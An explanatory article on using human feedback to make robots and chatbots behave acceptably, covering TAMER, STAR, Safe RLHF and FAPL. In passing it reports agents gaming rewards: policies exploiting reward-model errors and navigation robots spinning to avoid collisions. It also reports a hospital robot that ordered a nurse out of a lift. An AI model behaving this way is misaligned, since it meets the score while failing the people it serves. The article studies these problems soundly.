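# Online human feedback on the social acceptability of learned agent behaviour

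## Social acceptability and the ways a rating can change an agent

Agents trained by machine learning, such as robots, game-playing programs and chatbots, can do the job their designers set and still behave in ways that the people around them find rude, intrusive or out of place. For example, a robot serving drinks at a party might take the shortest path to a guest and arrive without spilling, but pass between two people who have to stop talking and step back. If the robot's score is drinks delivered per minute, it scores well on this trip despite the interruption.

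If a robot moved into the middle of a group conversation, most people would notice that something was wrong, though few could state the rule it broke. People who stand and talk arrange themselves around an empty space to which they have "equal, direct, and exclusive access" (*F-formation Detection*, 2014). *A Toolkit to Generate Social Navigation Datasets* (Baghel, 2020) lists entering that space among the things a robot should avoid, along with getting in the way of people who are walking. *Egocentric Robots in a Human-Centric World?* (Müller and Richert, 2024) gives interrupting human conversations as its example of how social robots in public places violate norms.

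St. Olavs hospital in Trondheim was the first in Scandinavia to adopt automated vehicles that drive through its corridors between pick-up and delivery points, according to Norwegian SciTech News' *An automated box on wheels* (2021). The vehicles steer around people and obstacles well enough. But the article reports that in their first configuration they took priority over all other lift users, and that a nurse told researchers a robot had ordered her to leave a lift because the robot was using it. Engineers wrote that rule by hand, but an agent that learned from a score for prompt deliveries could arrive at the same rule without anyone writing it.

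### Acceptability apart from success, safety and satisfaction

A behaviour is socially acceptable if the people it affects judge it appropriate in its setting, whether or not it achieves the task. The literature uses the term more loosely. In *What is (Un)Acceptable?*, Koelle, Olsson and colleagues (2019) propose reserving "acceptance" for how people have received a technology and "acceptability" for a quality that a design has or lacks, but they concede that hardly anyone observes the distinction. They also treat acceptance as a continuing decision that changes over time. A machine can therefore seem to improve when only the people have changed.

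Acceptability and task success are mostly easy to tell apart, but they overlap. For robots that move among people, *Doing Right by Not Doing Wrong in Human-Robot Collaboration* (2022) treats minimising distance as part of the task of travelling to a goal, and personal space and passing to the right as social matters. Facing the direction of travel belongs to both, since a robot that doesn't can be inefficient as well as awkward to be around.

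Sometimes the task should take priority over social acceptability. Francis, Pérez-D'Arpino and colleagues (2023), in *Principles and Guidelines for Evaluating Social Robot Navigation Algorithms*, give the example of a robot bringing an emergency drug to a doctor, where arriving matters more than politeness. They formalise this by treating safety, comfort, politeness and several other principles as objectives alongside the main one, with weights that depend on the context. Bystanders who knew what the robot was carrying would probably call a brusque manoeuvre acceptable, but object to the same manoeuvre at a party.

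Social acceptability requires more than safety. Francis and colleagues ask that a robot harm nobody and, separately, that it cause no annoyance or stress. A robot that reliably stops half a metre behind someone's back meets the first requirement, but it is well inside the 1.2 metres they give as personal distance.

Satisfaction is also a poor stand-in for social acceptability, because it is usually the satisfaction of the person who gave the order. *LUDIUS* (2026), a benchmark of everyday social rules for robots, includes the rule that a household robot must never tell one resident's secret to the person it is kept from. A resident who asks for the secret and gets it may be very satisfied, even though the robot has broken the rule. Koelle and colleagues separate the user's view of an interaction from the bystander's. In the drinks robot example, the guest who gets the drink has no complaint,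 but bystanders may.

Researchers mostly measure acceptability by asking people to rate behaviour. MannersDB, a dataset that *GRACE* (2024) describes, contains 11,050 annotations of 750 virtual home scenes with a robot called Pepper. Annotators scored the acceptability of eight robot actions, such as vacuuming or carrying warm food, from 1 to 5. Averaging such scores can hide disagreement. If half the raters give a 5 and half give a 1, the mean is 3, the same as if everyone had given a 3. In *StARS*, Ozbey, Doğan and colleagues (2026) trained models to predict each person's scores instead of the average, which improved agreement with the raters on two datasets. That would be hard to explain if the disagreement were only noise, so acceptability always has to be defined relative to particular people.

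### Policy, reward and the feedback loop

A policy is the learned rule an agent uses to choose its next action from what it observes. A reward is a number the agent receives after acting, and training adjusts the policy so that the agent collects more reward over time. *Reinforcement Learning Approaches in Social Robotics* (Akalin and Loutfi, 2021) describes this process as trial and error in discrete steps, in which the agent observes a state, takes an action, moves to the next state and receives a reward. A discount factor between 0 and 1 sets how much later rewards count.

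Human feedback can supply that number. The agent acts, a person judges the behaviour, software turns the judgement into a signal, and the signal changes what the agent does later. Broekens, in *Robot Learning from Feedback*, defines feedback as a human observer's signal about how appropriate a behaviour was for the time and place.

The judgement arrives after the actions that led to it, so the learning algorithm has to spread it back over them. Suppose the drinks robot turns left, heads for the gap and drives through, and a guest then presses a button worth −1. With a discount factor of 0.9, the last action is assigned −1, the one before it −0.9 and the left turn −0.81. A single press is weak evidence, but over many parties the values settle near the total reward the robot can expect after each choice, and it turns left less often.

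Disapproval also has to outweigh the extra task reward the robot gets from behaving rudely. Suppose, again with invented numbers and this time ignoring the discount, that a delivery earns 10 points and each second subtracts 1. The route through the conversation takes four seconds and earns 6 points, while the route around it takes seven and earns 3. If a rater's disapproval subtracts 2 points, the rude route still earns 4 and the robot keeps using it. If disapproval subtracts 5, the rude route earns only 1 and the robot goes around. When the penalty is set too low relative to the value of speed, people can object every time without changing what the robot does.

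Adding the person's number to the task's number is only one option. Broekens, drawing on experiments by Bradley Knox and Peter Stone, also describes treating the feedback as an estimate of long-run value, and considers it unsettled which option is best. (TAMER, a method that Knox and Stone built, can do without the task's number and choose whatever action it predicts the trainer will rate highest.)

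The judgement can take two forms. Explicit feedback is given on purpose, such as a rating, a button press or a spoken comment. Implicit feedback is inferred from a reaction, such as a facial expression or walking away. Explicit feedback is the easiest to learn from, while implicit feedback is often much more plentiful and may carry finer detail, according to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023). Broekens mentions MINERVA, a museum guide robot that learned from the number of people present. This method has the advantage that visitors had to do nothing special, but the count does not distinguish people who leave because they dislike the robot's behaviour from people who leave because they are hungry.

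Explicit signals are also ambiguous. Broekens notes that people who teach robots mix judgments of the last action with hints about the next one. An algorithm that treats a hint as a reward will credit the wrong action.

### Four routes from a judgement to a change

The most direct method is to use a person's score for an action or a whole episode as the reward, as with the guest's button. This needs no extra model, but every score needs a person's attention, and Akalin and Loutfi note that people give feedback less often as training goes on.

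A rater can instead choose the better of two behaviours. Developers collect many such choices, use them to train a reward model that predicts how people would score new behaviour, and then tune the policy to raise its predicted scores. *Humanline* (2025) gives this as the usual meaning of reinforcement learning from human feedback. The reward model lets the policy train without a person watching, but the policy can also learn to exploit the model's mistakes.

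With approval, a person accepts, replaces or blocks each action the agent proposes before it is carried out, so the people affected are never exposed to the worst proposals. The agent can learn from this only if the record includes both what it proposed and what the person did instead. *Physical AI* (2026) warns that a model may otherwise attribute the human's behaviour to the policy.

The last route is a correction in words that the agent keeps in memory. Somebody says, for example, "Please don't discuss that in front of other people" (a line from *LUDIUS*), and the system stores the sentence and gives it to the model again on later occasions. The model's parameters don't change, so the correction lasts only as long as the memory and works only if the agent retrieves it at the right moment.

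Real systems combine these approaches. For example, *Training in Deployment* (2026) describes a method called RLIF that treats a person's intervention as a reward signal, so that a takeover also trains the policy.

Agents built on modern language models still need human feedback on social acceptability, even though they start with some common sense. In *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence*, Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2024) point out that such a model already encodes that a sweet wrapper is less likely to belong to someone than a phone is. They think one can tell a cleaning robot to behave as a human janitor would. This counts against the older assumption that designers must spell out common sense piece by piece. But their theory also helps to explain why feedback is still needed. Many norms are implicit, such as the proper distance from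 a conversation partner, and people agree on what violates them but can't word the rule. Standards also differ between communities and change over time. A rater can press a button when the agent violates a norm, even if nobody could have written that norm into its instructions.

### Feedback during training and after it

Online feedback consists of judgements of the agent's current behaviour that are used to change it, either after each action or in repeated rounds, whereas MannersDB is a fixed dataset. A learning agent gets into situations that its teachers never recorded, and Celemin, Pérez-Dattari and colleagues (2022), in *Interactive Imitation Learning in Robotics*, make this the main argument for feedback on the learner's own behaviour. For example, recordings of a tactful waiter who never interrupts conversations contain no examples of how to back out after interrupting one.

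People's feedback can also change a robot offline. *Robots in organizations* (Mutlu and Forlizzi, 2008) reports an ethnographic study of a hospital's delivery robot. According to the University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Mutlu's work on robots in NewScientist*, the robot's maker, Aethon, used the findings to improve its design. The hospital staff's judgements thus reached the robot through researchers and a redesign, without a signal that changed a policy directly.

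During training, the judges are often recruits and a bad action may do little harm, especially in simulation. After release, the judges can be users and bystanders who have to live with the behaviour, so their judgements are more relevant and the agent's mistakes are more serious. *Position* (2026) argues that agents should keep learning at this stage, because ignoring feedback from use means giving up performance indefinitely. The argument is sound but incomplete, because a policy that changes in use can also get worse before anyone has tested the new version. *Physical AI* recommends checking the quality of each batch of new training data and keeping every model version traceable.

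Developers choose separately how quickly the signal takes effect. With immediate updates, a rating changes the policy before the next action or soon after, so the rater can see the result, but one careless press can do damage. With repeated rounds, developers gather judgements on the current policy, retrain it, redeploy it and gather more. *Training in Deployment* describes an approach between these two. The robot keeps working and collecting human interventions while a separate process trains, and the updated policy loads only between episodes.

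### What a claim of correction needs

An agent's improvement after feedback may have other causes. Even the people who gave the feedback can struggle to tell whether it caused the improvement, and *Assessing Policy Updates* (2025) notes that researchers have paid less attention to this problem than to how agents learn.

To show that feedback corrected an agent, researchers need at least a measurement of acceptability from before the feedback, made in the same way as the later one. *Point of View* (2026) describes a study in which participants rated identical robot trajectories from overhead, from close by and from farther off. Their ratings of sociability and disturbance differed significantly between viewpoints. A team that measured from overhead before the feedback and from close by afterwards could therefore report a change in the robot's behaviour when there was none.

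It also needs a comparison group of similar people who spend the same time with an agent that does not learn from them. Koelle and colleagues warn of novelty effects in evaluations, where the newness of a prototype affects how people respond to it. Novelty wears off during a study whether or not the agent learns, and it can raise or lower ratings.

It also needs held-out raters, who judge the final behaviour but whose judgements were not used to train it. SocNav1, a dataset of navigation ratings that Ozbey and colleagues used, has 9,280 annotations from only 12 people, or about 773 each. A policy fitted to those ratings might satisfy those 12 people but not others. *Physical AI* calls for held-out scenes and objects too, since an agent may have learned to behave acceptably in only one room.

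An invented example shows how much the comparison group can matter. Raters judge 60% of an agent's actions acceptable at the start and 78% after a period of feedback. When a human controls the same agent remotely, raters accept 90%. Even a human operator won't reach 100%, because some raters will dislike having the robot there at all. The agent has gained 18 of the 30 points between its starting level and the human level, so feedback seems to have closed 60% of the gap.

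Now add a second agent that also starts at 60% and gets no feedback. Its acceptability rises to 66%, because raters grow used to having it around. Those 6 points would presumably have come to the first agent anyway. Only 12 of its 18 points are due to feedback, and 12 out of 30 is 40%. In general:

share of the gap closed = (rise with feedback − rise without feedback) ÷ (reference level − starting level)

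The share of the gap that feedback closed depends on the choice of denominator, which is a convention. Someone could argue that familiarity had already narrowed the gap to the 24 points between 66 and 90, so feedback closed half of it. Raters might also have warmed to the human-controlled agent, so a careful team would measure its rating again at the end of the study.

Chance matters more than either of these in a small study. If the 78% and the 66% each come from 100 independently judged actions, the 95% confidence interval for the 12-point difference runs from about zero to 24 points, and the share of the gap closed could be anywhere from zero to 80%. With 1,000 actions in each group, the range for that share narrows to roughly 27% to 53%, if we treat the starting level and the reference as exact. These ranges would be wider if a few raters made many judgements each, because one person's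 ratings tend to resemble each other.

If a study has no reference level, nobody can tell whether a rise of 12 points is most of the achievable improvement or a small part of it.

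## Team Tetris with separate signals for effectiveness and acceptability

A trainer with only one approval key and one disapproval key must use the same key to reject an ineffective move and an effective one that treats somebody badly. Alkoby, Rath and Stone (2018), in *Ad hoc Teamwork and Moral Feedback as a Framework*, tested whether agents learn social rules better when the trainer can signal socially unacceptable behaviour on a separate channel. Their method, STAR, extends TAMER, an earlier method with only one channel.

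### How TAMER learns from key presses

In *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement*, Knox and Stone (2009) had people use TAMER ("Training an Agent Manually via Evaluative Reinforcement") to train an agent to play Tetris, a game in which blocks fall one at a time and a row disappears when full. The trainer watches the game and presses "p" to approve or "n" to disapprove. Knox and Stone told the trainers that a press applies to the previous piece and that they have until the next piece finishes falling to give it. Pressing several times makes the feedback stronger, and the trainer may press nothing.

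The agent's model predicts the score the trainer would give any placement on any board. When a new piece appears, the agent adds up the trainer's presses since the previous piece appeared. If this total isn't zero, the agent subtracts the score it had predicted from the total and uses the error to adjust the model. Then it predicts a score for every possible placement of the new piece and picks the placement with the highest score.

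As a simplified example, suppose the model considers only the number of covered gaps a placement leaves, with an initial weight of 0. The agent leaves two gaps and the trainer presses "n" once, which gives a score of −1. The model predicted 0, so the error is −1. With a step size of 0.01, the weight changes by 0.01 × −1 × 2 = −0.02. For the next piece, the model predicts −0.06 for a placement that leaves three gaps and 0 for one that leaves none, so the agent chooses the one without gaps, even though the trainer has never judged either placement. Knox and Stone's model worked the same way with more features of the board.

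The model does not change when the trainer gives no feedback. Knox and Stone reason that the trainer may have stopped paying attention, or may have left because the agent already plays well enough.

A TAMER agent picks the move with the best predicted immediate score. Knox and Stone assume that an attentive trainer has already thought about a move's consequences when judging it, so TAMER, unlike the learning algorithm in the drinks robot example, doesn't pass a score back over a long chain of earlier moves. Timing was still a problem in their second task, where a simulated car acted about every 150 milliseconds, too fast for anyone to judge single actions. The algorithm therefore spread each press over what the car had done between 0.2 and 0.6 seconds earlier.

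Nine people trained Tetris agents, and at least a quarter of them couldn't program. After two practice runs, their agents cleared an average of 65.89 rows in the third game. Knox and Stone compare this with an algorithm that learned without a trainer, which cleared 5 rows in its third game and peaked at 50 after about 120. Other algorithms eventually cleared hundreds of thousands of rows, but they needed thousands of games. TAMER's advantage was speed, which matters if a person has to sit through the training.

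Knox and Stone told the trainers to aim for as many cleared rows as possible, so pressing "n" meant that a move was poor play. TAMER would have allowed them to press the key for any other reason, but the agent could not have told the reasons apart.

### A second channel that filters the choice

STAR ("Socially Training Agents via Reinforcement") gives the trainer separate buttons for rating whether a move is effective and whether it is permissible. Alkoby, Rath and Stone, in *Teaching Social Behavior through Human Reinforcement for Ad hoc Teamwork*, give the example of a robot that has to wait in line with people. Pushing to the front may be very effective, but the robot needs to learn that it is unacceptable.

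The agent learns two models. One predicts effectiveness as a number, as in TAMER, while the other predicts permissibility as 1 or 0. To choose a move, the agent takes the one with the highest predicted effectiveness and checks whether the second model allows it. If not, the agent tries the next most effective move, and continues down the list until one passes. In short:

chosen move = the move with the highest predicted effectiveness among those predicted to be permissible

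The filter rejects an unacceptable move however effective it is. That works for preventing queue-jumping, but it would also stop the robot carrying an emergency drug from making a brusque manoeuvre that most bystanders would forgive. Alkoby and colleagues acknowledge that strictly dividing actions into permissible and unacceptable is too simple for morality, since killing someone is worse than stealing a dollar, and they propose relaxing the division in later work.

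They also assume that every situation offers at least one permissible move. Otherwise the agent could go through the entire list and find no move it is allowed to make. In Tetris a designer can choose rules that make the assumption hold, but in a crowded corridor every path may annoy somebody, and so may standing still. A practical system would need some way to pick the least bad option, and a yes-or-no model can't rank unacceptable options.

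The filter can also make mistakes that are hard to correct through feedback. If the model wrongly blocks a harmless move, the agent never makes it, so the trainer can't approve it, whereas the trainer can object to a rude move that the model wrongly allows. The model may still recover by generalising from similar moves, but only someone who reviewed each proposed action could correct the error directly.

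### Two agents with different tastes in colour

To test STAR, Alkoby and colleagues needed a game in which a move could help the team and still bother a teammate. They had two agents take turns in one shared game of Tetris, with red, green and blue blocks. Both agents gained from every row the team cleared, but each had its own preferences about which colours should lie next to each other. The first agent liked red beside green, which the second strongly disliked, and disliked red beside blue, which the second strongly preferred. Both liked green beside blue.

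The first agent might complete a row by putting a red block beside a green one, which scores for the team but goes against its partner's preferences. Whether this is allowed depends on the team's social code, which sets how far an agent must consider the others' preferences. Alkoby and colleagues tried two codes, called "global" and "simple", and regard both as common in real societies. Because each code is an exact rule, a program can work out from the colours and preferences whether a move is permissible, which it couldn't do for interrupting a conversation.

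The trainer in the experiment was also a program, which Alkoby and colleagues built for consistency. It gave feedback according to a policy that a human had taught it beforehand. They concede that this policy was not the best possible, but argue that this doesn't affect their results because they were interested in permissibility. That is reasonable for comparing designs, since the imperfections are the same for all of them. But human trainers can get bored, press the wrong button or raise their standards as the agent improves, and the program doesn't reproduce this. Most of Knox and Stone's human trainers had stopped giving feedback by the end of the fifth game.

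Each design played the same ten games with the blocks in the same order, so luck with the blocks can't explain the differences. There were four designs:

- Effectiveness alone: the agents heard only whether a move was effective. They cleared the most rows and made many unacceptable moves.
- Social alone: the agents heard only whether a move was permissible. They had the highest share of permissible moves and cleared the fewest rows.
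- Blended: the agents got both judgements through one channel. They cleared nearly as many rows as with effectiveness feedback alone, and in most cases made about as many unacceptable moves.
- Parallel, the full STAR design: the agents got the judgements on two channels and improved on both measures over the ten games.

The blended result matters most here because those agents received the social feedback, but it made little difference to how they behaved. Alkoby and colleagues point out that the original TAMER is equivalent to the blended design if the trainer considers social acceptability as well as effectiveness.

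Alkoby and colleagues calculated the most rows a team could clear in each game using only permissible moves, because a row count alone would be unfair to agents that obey a code. In the last three games, the parallel design came very close to this upper bound, and its results started to rise and fall with the bound from game to game.

The bound could be low, though. Alkoby and colleagues left the effectiveness-alone and blended designs off the graph for the simple code because they cleared so many more rows than the other two. Obeying the simple code therefore greatly reduced the number of rows that agents cleared, and STAR only kept any further loss small.

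The experiment has the good comparison group that a claim of correction requires, since the agents trained on effectiveness alone show what happens without social feedback. It lacks the held-out raters that are also required, because no person judged the final behaviour. The agents learned to follow a formula, and the experiment can't show whether people would have found their play considerate.

### Why the blended signal fails

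In a combined score, disapproval can be too weak to change the agent's choice, as with the drinks robot. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the agent has three moves worth 9, 6 and 4 for the task, and the first is unacceptable. If disapproval subtracts 2 points, the first move drops to 7 and still scores highest. A filter would instead remove that move, and the agent would take the one worth 6.

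A larger penalty would fix this board, but on another the unacceptable move might be worth 15 and the best permissible one still 6, so the penalty would have to exceed 9. The trainer would have to know the difference each time and press the key accordingly. A penalty of 100 would cover all of these cases in principle, but in a learned model, a very large penalty for one move also lowers the predicted scores of harmless moves that resemble it.

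This example illustrates the problem but differs from the blended design that Alkoby and colleagues tested. In their design, the agent gets positive feedback if a move is effective or acceptable, and negative feedback if it is ineffective or unacceptable. A move that is effective but unacceptable therefore gets one of each, as does a move that is acceptable but ineffective. If the two signals are added together, both moves score zero and the agent can't tell them apart. TAMER's original algorithm would treat that zero as no feedback and learn nothing from either move.

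The experiment can't show how much of the parallel design's benefit comes from its strict filter. Unlike the blended design, the parallel one both learns the judgements separately and applies one of them as a strict filter. Alkoby and colleagues didn't test agents that learn two separate models and then add the predictions with a fixed weight, which would have separated the two effects.

### Separate judgements from live people

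In *What am I allowed to do here?* (2020), a live person taught permissions to Pepper, the robot from the MannersDB scenes. At each new location, Pepper asked three questions about whether it was allowed to do something there, which took about 10 seconds, and updated its list of norms with the answers. It learned norms for ten locations without forgetting earlier ones. But the experimenter gave the answers, taking them from previous studies, and the experiment didn't compare this channel with a blended one.

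Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023) did make that comparison with paid raters in *Safe RLHF*, although their agent was a chatbot and their second signal concerned harm, which is narrower than social acceptability. Raters compared two replies to the same prompt and said separately which was more helpful and which was more harmless. They also marked each reply as safe or unsafe. A rater can thus judge a reply that explains how to become a serial killer as more helpful but less harmless, without having to decide which matters more.

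When Dai and colleagues asked for a single overall preference instead, raters agreed with each other 61.65% of the time. With separate questions, they agreed 69.00% of the time on helpfulness and 66.53% on safety, which are modest gains. The difference was larger in the quality checks, where researchers approved at least 90% of the separate labels they inspected but fewer than 80% of the overall preferences. A chatbot trained on the overall preferences became clearly more helpful, but its harmlessness improved much less than with separate labels. This resembles the result of blending the signals in Tetris, except that here people supplied the judgements.

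Dai and colleagues also tested a combination that the Tetris experiment left out. They trained one model to predict helpfulness and another to predict harm, then multiplied the harm score by a fixed weight and subtracted it from the helpfulness score. They tried seven weights between 0.01 and 100. Low weights led to more harmful responses, and high weights led to less helpful ones. Weights of 1 and 2 did better, but still worse than Safe RLHF, which raises the weight during training when the average predicted harm is above a limit and lowers it when the average is below. GPT-4, a language model, judged this comparison, so the evidence from live people is stronger for collecting the two judgements separately than for any particular way of combining them.

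Over three rounds of fresh labelling and retraining, the share of replies that raters marked as harmful fell from 53.08% to 2.45%. This drop can't all be attributed to the separate channels, because from the second round researchers also wrote prompts meant to provoke harmful replies and added them to the training. The version with a single overall preference used only first-round replies, so how much it would have improved over three rounds is unknown.

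Unlike STAR's filter, Safe RLHF limits average harm, so a model can meet the limit and still give an occasional harmful reply. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) adds that the method doesn't formally guarantee that the trained model will meet this limit. Researchers have kept the two models but changed how they use them. For example, *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) leaves the chatbot's parameters unchanged and weighs reward against harm as the chatbot generates a reply. Its timing is closer to STAR's, but it still trades one score against the other.

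All of these methods depend on the second model having learned the right thing. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) reports cases in which the harm model from Safe RLHF differed widely from expert judgement because it penalised certain terms heavily regardless of context. One test prompt comes from a user whose book includes a jailbreak scene. A filter that made the same mistake would block an acceptable reply, however helpful the first model predicted it to be.

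## Robots in crowds trained on comparisons of recorded paths

A rule such as "keep 0.5 metres away from people" ignores context, as does a harm model that penalises certain terms wherever they occur. If two people are talking two metres apart, a narrow robot that drives midway between them stays more than half a metre from both, so it obeys the rule even though it cuts through their conversation. In a full lift, the same robot breaks the rule just by standing there, though most passengers wouldn't mind.

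To avoid relying on such rules, Wang, Wang and Min (2022), in *Feedback-efficient Active Preference Learning for Socially Aware Robot Navigation*, trained a robot on people's choices between two paths. They believe their method, FAPL, was the first to apply this kind of learning to robots moving among pedestrians.

### What the hand-written reward leaves out

Earlier researchers trained robots to move through crowds using a reward with four cases. The robot gets 1 for reaching its goal, −0.25 for a collision, −0.1 + d/2 for being less than 0.2 metres from a person, where d is the distance in metres, and 0 otherwise. The penalty for being too close is therefore 0.05 at 0.1 metres and falls to zero at 0.2 metres.

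Such rewards therefore penalise sudden stops, swerving and coming up fast behind someone only when these bring the robot very close to a person. Wang and colleagues add that robots learn to exploit these rewards, for example by repeatedly turning 180 degrees to avoid collisions. A designer could add penalties for turning and stopping, but would have to guess how much each matters to people and would probably still miss something.

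The agent can also copy a person who drives the robot properly, but good demonstrations are hard to collect and may include no mistakes to learn from.

### From a choice between two clips to a reward

Preference learning needs only a choice from the rater. It works in a loop:

1. The robot drives around, usually in a simulator, and software records its path and the positions of the people nearby.
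2. The software cuts the recordings into short segments and shows a rater two of them.
3. The rater picks the better one or calls it a tie.
4. The software adjusts a reward model so that preferred segments get higher scores.
5. The policy trains on those scores, which changes how the robot drives, and the rater judges new pairs.

The reward model scores each moment of a segment and adds the scores up. To learn from a rater's choice, the software has to turn two totals, R_A and R_B, into a prediction of what the rater will say. The usual formula is the Bradley–Terry model, which two statisticians published in 1952:

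P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(R_A − R_B)))

Suppose the model gives segment A a total of 2.0 and segment B a total of 1.2. The difference is 0.8, so the predicted probability that the rater prefers A is 1 / (1 + exp(−0.8)), or 0.69. The training loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the model assigned to the rater's answer. The loss is −ln 0.69 = 0.37 if the rater picks A and −ln 0.31 = 1.17 if the rater picks B.

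Training then changes the gap between the two totals in proportion to the probability the model gave to the answer the rater did not choose. Each choice of A widens the gap in proportion to 0.31, and each choice of B narrows it in proportion to 0.69. If 69% of raters pick A, these changes cancel out (0.69 × 0.31 in each direction) and the gap stays at 0.8. The model therefore settles where its predicted probability of A matches the share of raters who chose A.

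The gap between the two paths' rewards shrinks to zero whether raters split evenly or all call the pair a tie. As with a mean score of 3, it is then impossible to tell from the reward model whether raters were divided or indifferent.

The predicted choice between two paths depends only on the difference between their totals, so adding 10 to both changes nothing. Raters would probably choose a path with a total of 2.0 over one with a total of 1.2, but people may still find both unacceptable.

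The rater also doesn't say which moment of a clip was bad. If a clip loses because of a sudden stop halfway through, the model can't learn that from a single answer. It needs many comparisons in which clips with sudden stops lose to otherwise similar clips.

### Choosing which pairs to show

FAPL's segments last about 15 seconds, so 1,500 comparisons of two segments each amount to about 12.5 hours of footage. Much of that would be wasted on pairs whose answers the model can already predict. Active query selection shows raters the pairs whose answers would improve the model most.

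FAPL picks the pairs whose predictions are least certain, as measured by entropy. Entropy is 1 bit for a 50:50 prediction, 0.89 bits for the 69:31 prediction above and 0.29 bits for 95:5. But a 50:50 prediction can arise either because the earlier answers don't show what raters care about or because the two clips are equally good, in which case the rater's answer is close to random.

*CRED* (Tung, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) uses a measure that separates these cases. It keeps a range of possible explanations of the rater's earlier answers and looks for the pair of clips expected to narrow that range most. Suppose the rater is equally likely to care about distance or about smooth movement. In one pair, clip A keeps its distance but jerks, while clip B is smooth but close. The chance that the rater prefers A is 90% if they care about distance and 10% if they care about smoothness, which averages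 to 50%. In another pair, the clips are equally distant and equally smooth, so the chance is 50% under both explanations and the answer would not help to tell them apart.

Both pairs have the maximum entropy of 1 bit. But if the rater picks A in the first pair, the probability that they care about distance rises from 50% to 90%, whereas no answer to the second pair changes it. The expected information gain is 0.53 bits for the first pair and zero for the second.

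CRED also generates its own clips. It samples possible preferences, plans the best path for each and compares those paths, altering the simulated surroundings if that would make the paths differ more. Tung and colleagues tested this on 25 people, who answered six questions per task. In a delivery task, CRED's learned reward had a median correlation of 0.78 with the target reward, compared with 0.57 and 0.38 for two other ways of choosing questions. Participants also found CRED's pairs easier to judge. However, the researchers had told them to express a preference for keeping the robot off asphalt roads. The result is good evidence that well-chosen questions save effort, but little evidence about whether six answers could capture a social preference, which people may hold less firmly and apply differently from place to place.

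The two clips should also be comparable. If one shows a packed hall and the other an empty one, the rater may be judging the hall rather than the robot. This can happen in FAPL, which draws both segments from a common store of recordings. *EnQuery* (2024), a method for robots that move near people, instead shows different paths with the same start, goal and surroundings. In its experiments, this yielded more information from a small number of questions than a common alternative, but it had not yet been tested with people.

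### Who trained FAPL, and on what

Ten students or professionals in robotics made 1,500 comparisons for FAPL and another 1,500 for APL, a stripped-down version that Wang and colleagues built to see which parts of the method mattered.

FAPL adds two steps to APL. An untrained robot moves mostly at random, so raters have little basis for preferring one clip to another. FAPL therefore first rewards the robot for reaching unfamiliar situations, which makes the clips more varied. The researchers also steered the simulated robot with a keyboard for 500 runs and mixed in these recordings, which gave raters some examples of good driving for comparison. Raters judged these demonstrations like any other clip, so they could prefer another clip to a clumsy demonstration.

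The raters watched a simulation of a flat space, 22 by 20 metres, in which the robot and the pedestrians are circles. The pedestrians walk towards their own goals and never hold conversations, so the raters could not have taught the robot to go around one. The pedestrians also don't react to the robot. The researchers chose this setting so that the robot would not learn to barge through and make everyone else give way, but it also meant that raters never saw a pedestrian hesitate or step back. The raters' viewpoint may matter too, as it did in *Point of View*, and other researchers have compared ratings in virtual reality with ratings on a flat screen.

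### Fewer close passes in simulation

Wang and colleagues compared FAPL and APL with three learning methods that used the hand-written reward, called CADRL, SARL and RGL. A fourth baseline, ORCA, plans paths on the assumption that everyone helps to avoid collisions. It crashed very often because the simulated pedestrians didn't cooperate. Each method faced 500 new scenarios at each of three crowd sizes, and with 15 pedestrians the results were:

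| Method | Source of the reward | Time to goal | Share of time too close to someone |
|---|---|---|---|
| CADRL | Hand-written | 41.3 s | 43.5% |
| SARL | Hand-written | 38.7 s | 25.1% |
| RGL | Hand-written | 32.7 s | 47.4% |
| APL | Comparisons | 31.9 s | 6.1% |
| FAPL | Comparisons, with demonstrations and exploration | 34.1 s | 4.8% |

The last column, which the researchers call "discomfort frequency", is the share of time that the robot spent within 0.3 metres of a pedestrian. It isn't based on anyone's report of discomfort, and the other simulation measures (success, collisions, running out of time and time to the goal) don't involve a person's judgement either.

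Part of the large gap between the two kinds of reward may come from how the researchers set the thresholds. The hand-written reward penalises the robot only within 0.2 metres, while the test counts everything within 0.3 metres. A robot that passes someone at 0.25 metres therefore gets no penalty in training but fails the test. A fairer baseline would have used the same hand-written reward with a penalty that starts at 0.3 metres or more. If that had also brought the robot down to 5%, a designer could have written by hand everything the comparisons taught it about distance.

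The demonstrations and the exploration do not seem to have been the main reason for the improvement, since APL reached 6.1% without them and they took off only another 1.3 points. FAPL did learn faster, overtaking APL after about 3,000 of the 10,000 training episodes, which may be more useful to anyone paying raters by the hour.

### Ten people walk with the robot

Wang and colleagues accept that distance alone can't measure social compliance, so they also had people walk around a real robot. Ten participants, with an average age of about 22, formed two groups. Each group walked with the robot in three scenarios, once each with SARL, APL and FAPL controlling it, for 18 tests in total. The order was random, and participants didn't know which program was in use. After each test, they rated the robot's behaviour for comfort and naturalness from 1 to 5.

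These ratings are people's judgements of acceptability, or of something close to it. The researchers split them by whether the participant had spent more than two seconds within 0.6 metres of the robot. Participants who had been close clearly favoured FAPL on both questions. The others gave all three programs middling scores for comfort, which the researchers attributed to a lack of experience with the robot.

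The split is sensible but can mislead, because the number of people who end up close to the robot depends partly on how it drives. A program that keeps the robot farther from people collects fewer ratings from this group, and those ratings may come from less typical encounters. Comparing everyone's scores would avoid this problem but would make the differences smaller.

The interviews help to explain the ratings. One participant liked that FAPL had turned right to make room before getting near. Another said that SARL kept stopping abruptly, which was annoying and made them nervous. The four-line reward doesn't cover abrupt stops, so this complaint fits the argument for comparisons. However, to protect the hardware, the researchers had programmed the robot to halt whenever a policy's command would have turned it more than 90 degrees. This safeguard may have caused some of the stops that people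 disliked. A policy that avoids sharp turns would still deserve credit for the smoother motion, but people might have complained about something else on a different robot.

The study used the same robot and the same people for all three programs, which controls for novelty reasonably well. The researchers don't say whether any of the 10 raters were among the 10 participants, so the final judges may not have been held-out raters. No one drove the robot by remote control for comparison, so it is unknown how much of the gap to a human-driven robot the training closed. The researchers didn't use the participants' ratings for further training. The feedback loop ran only in the simulator, with robotics people as judges.

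A follow-up gives the numbers for a similar comparison. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *NaviSTAR*, collected 5,000 comparisons from more than 10 supervisors and tested four versions of a robot on eight people. They combined two neural networks, one new and one older, with either a learned or a hand-written reward. Participants' answers on comfort and naturalness gave a score between 20 and 100:

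| | Hand-written reward | Reward from comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| Older network | 80 | 89 |
| New network | 86 | 93 |

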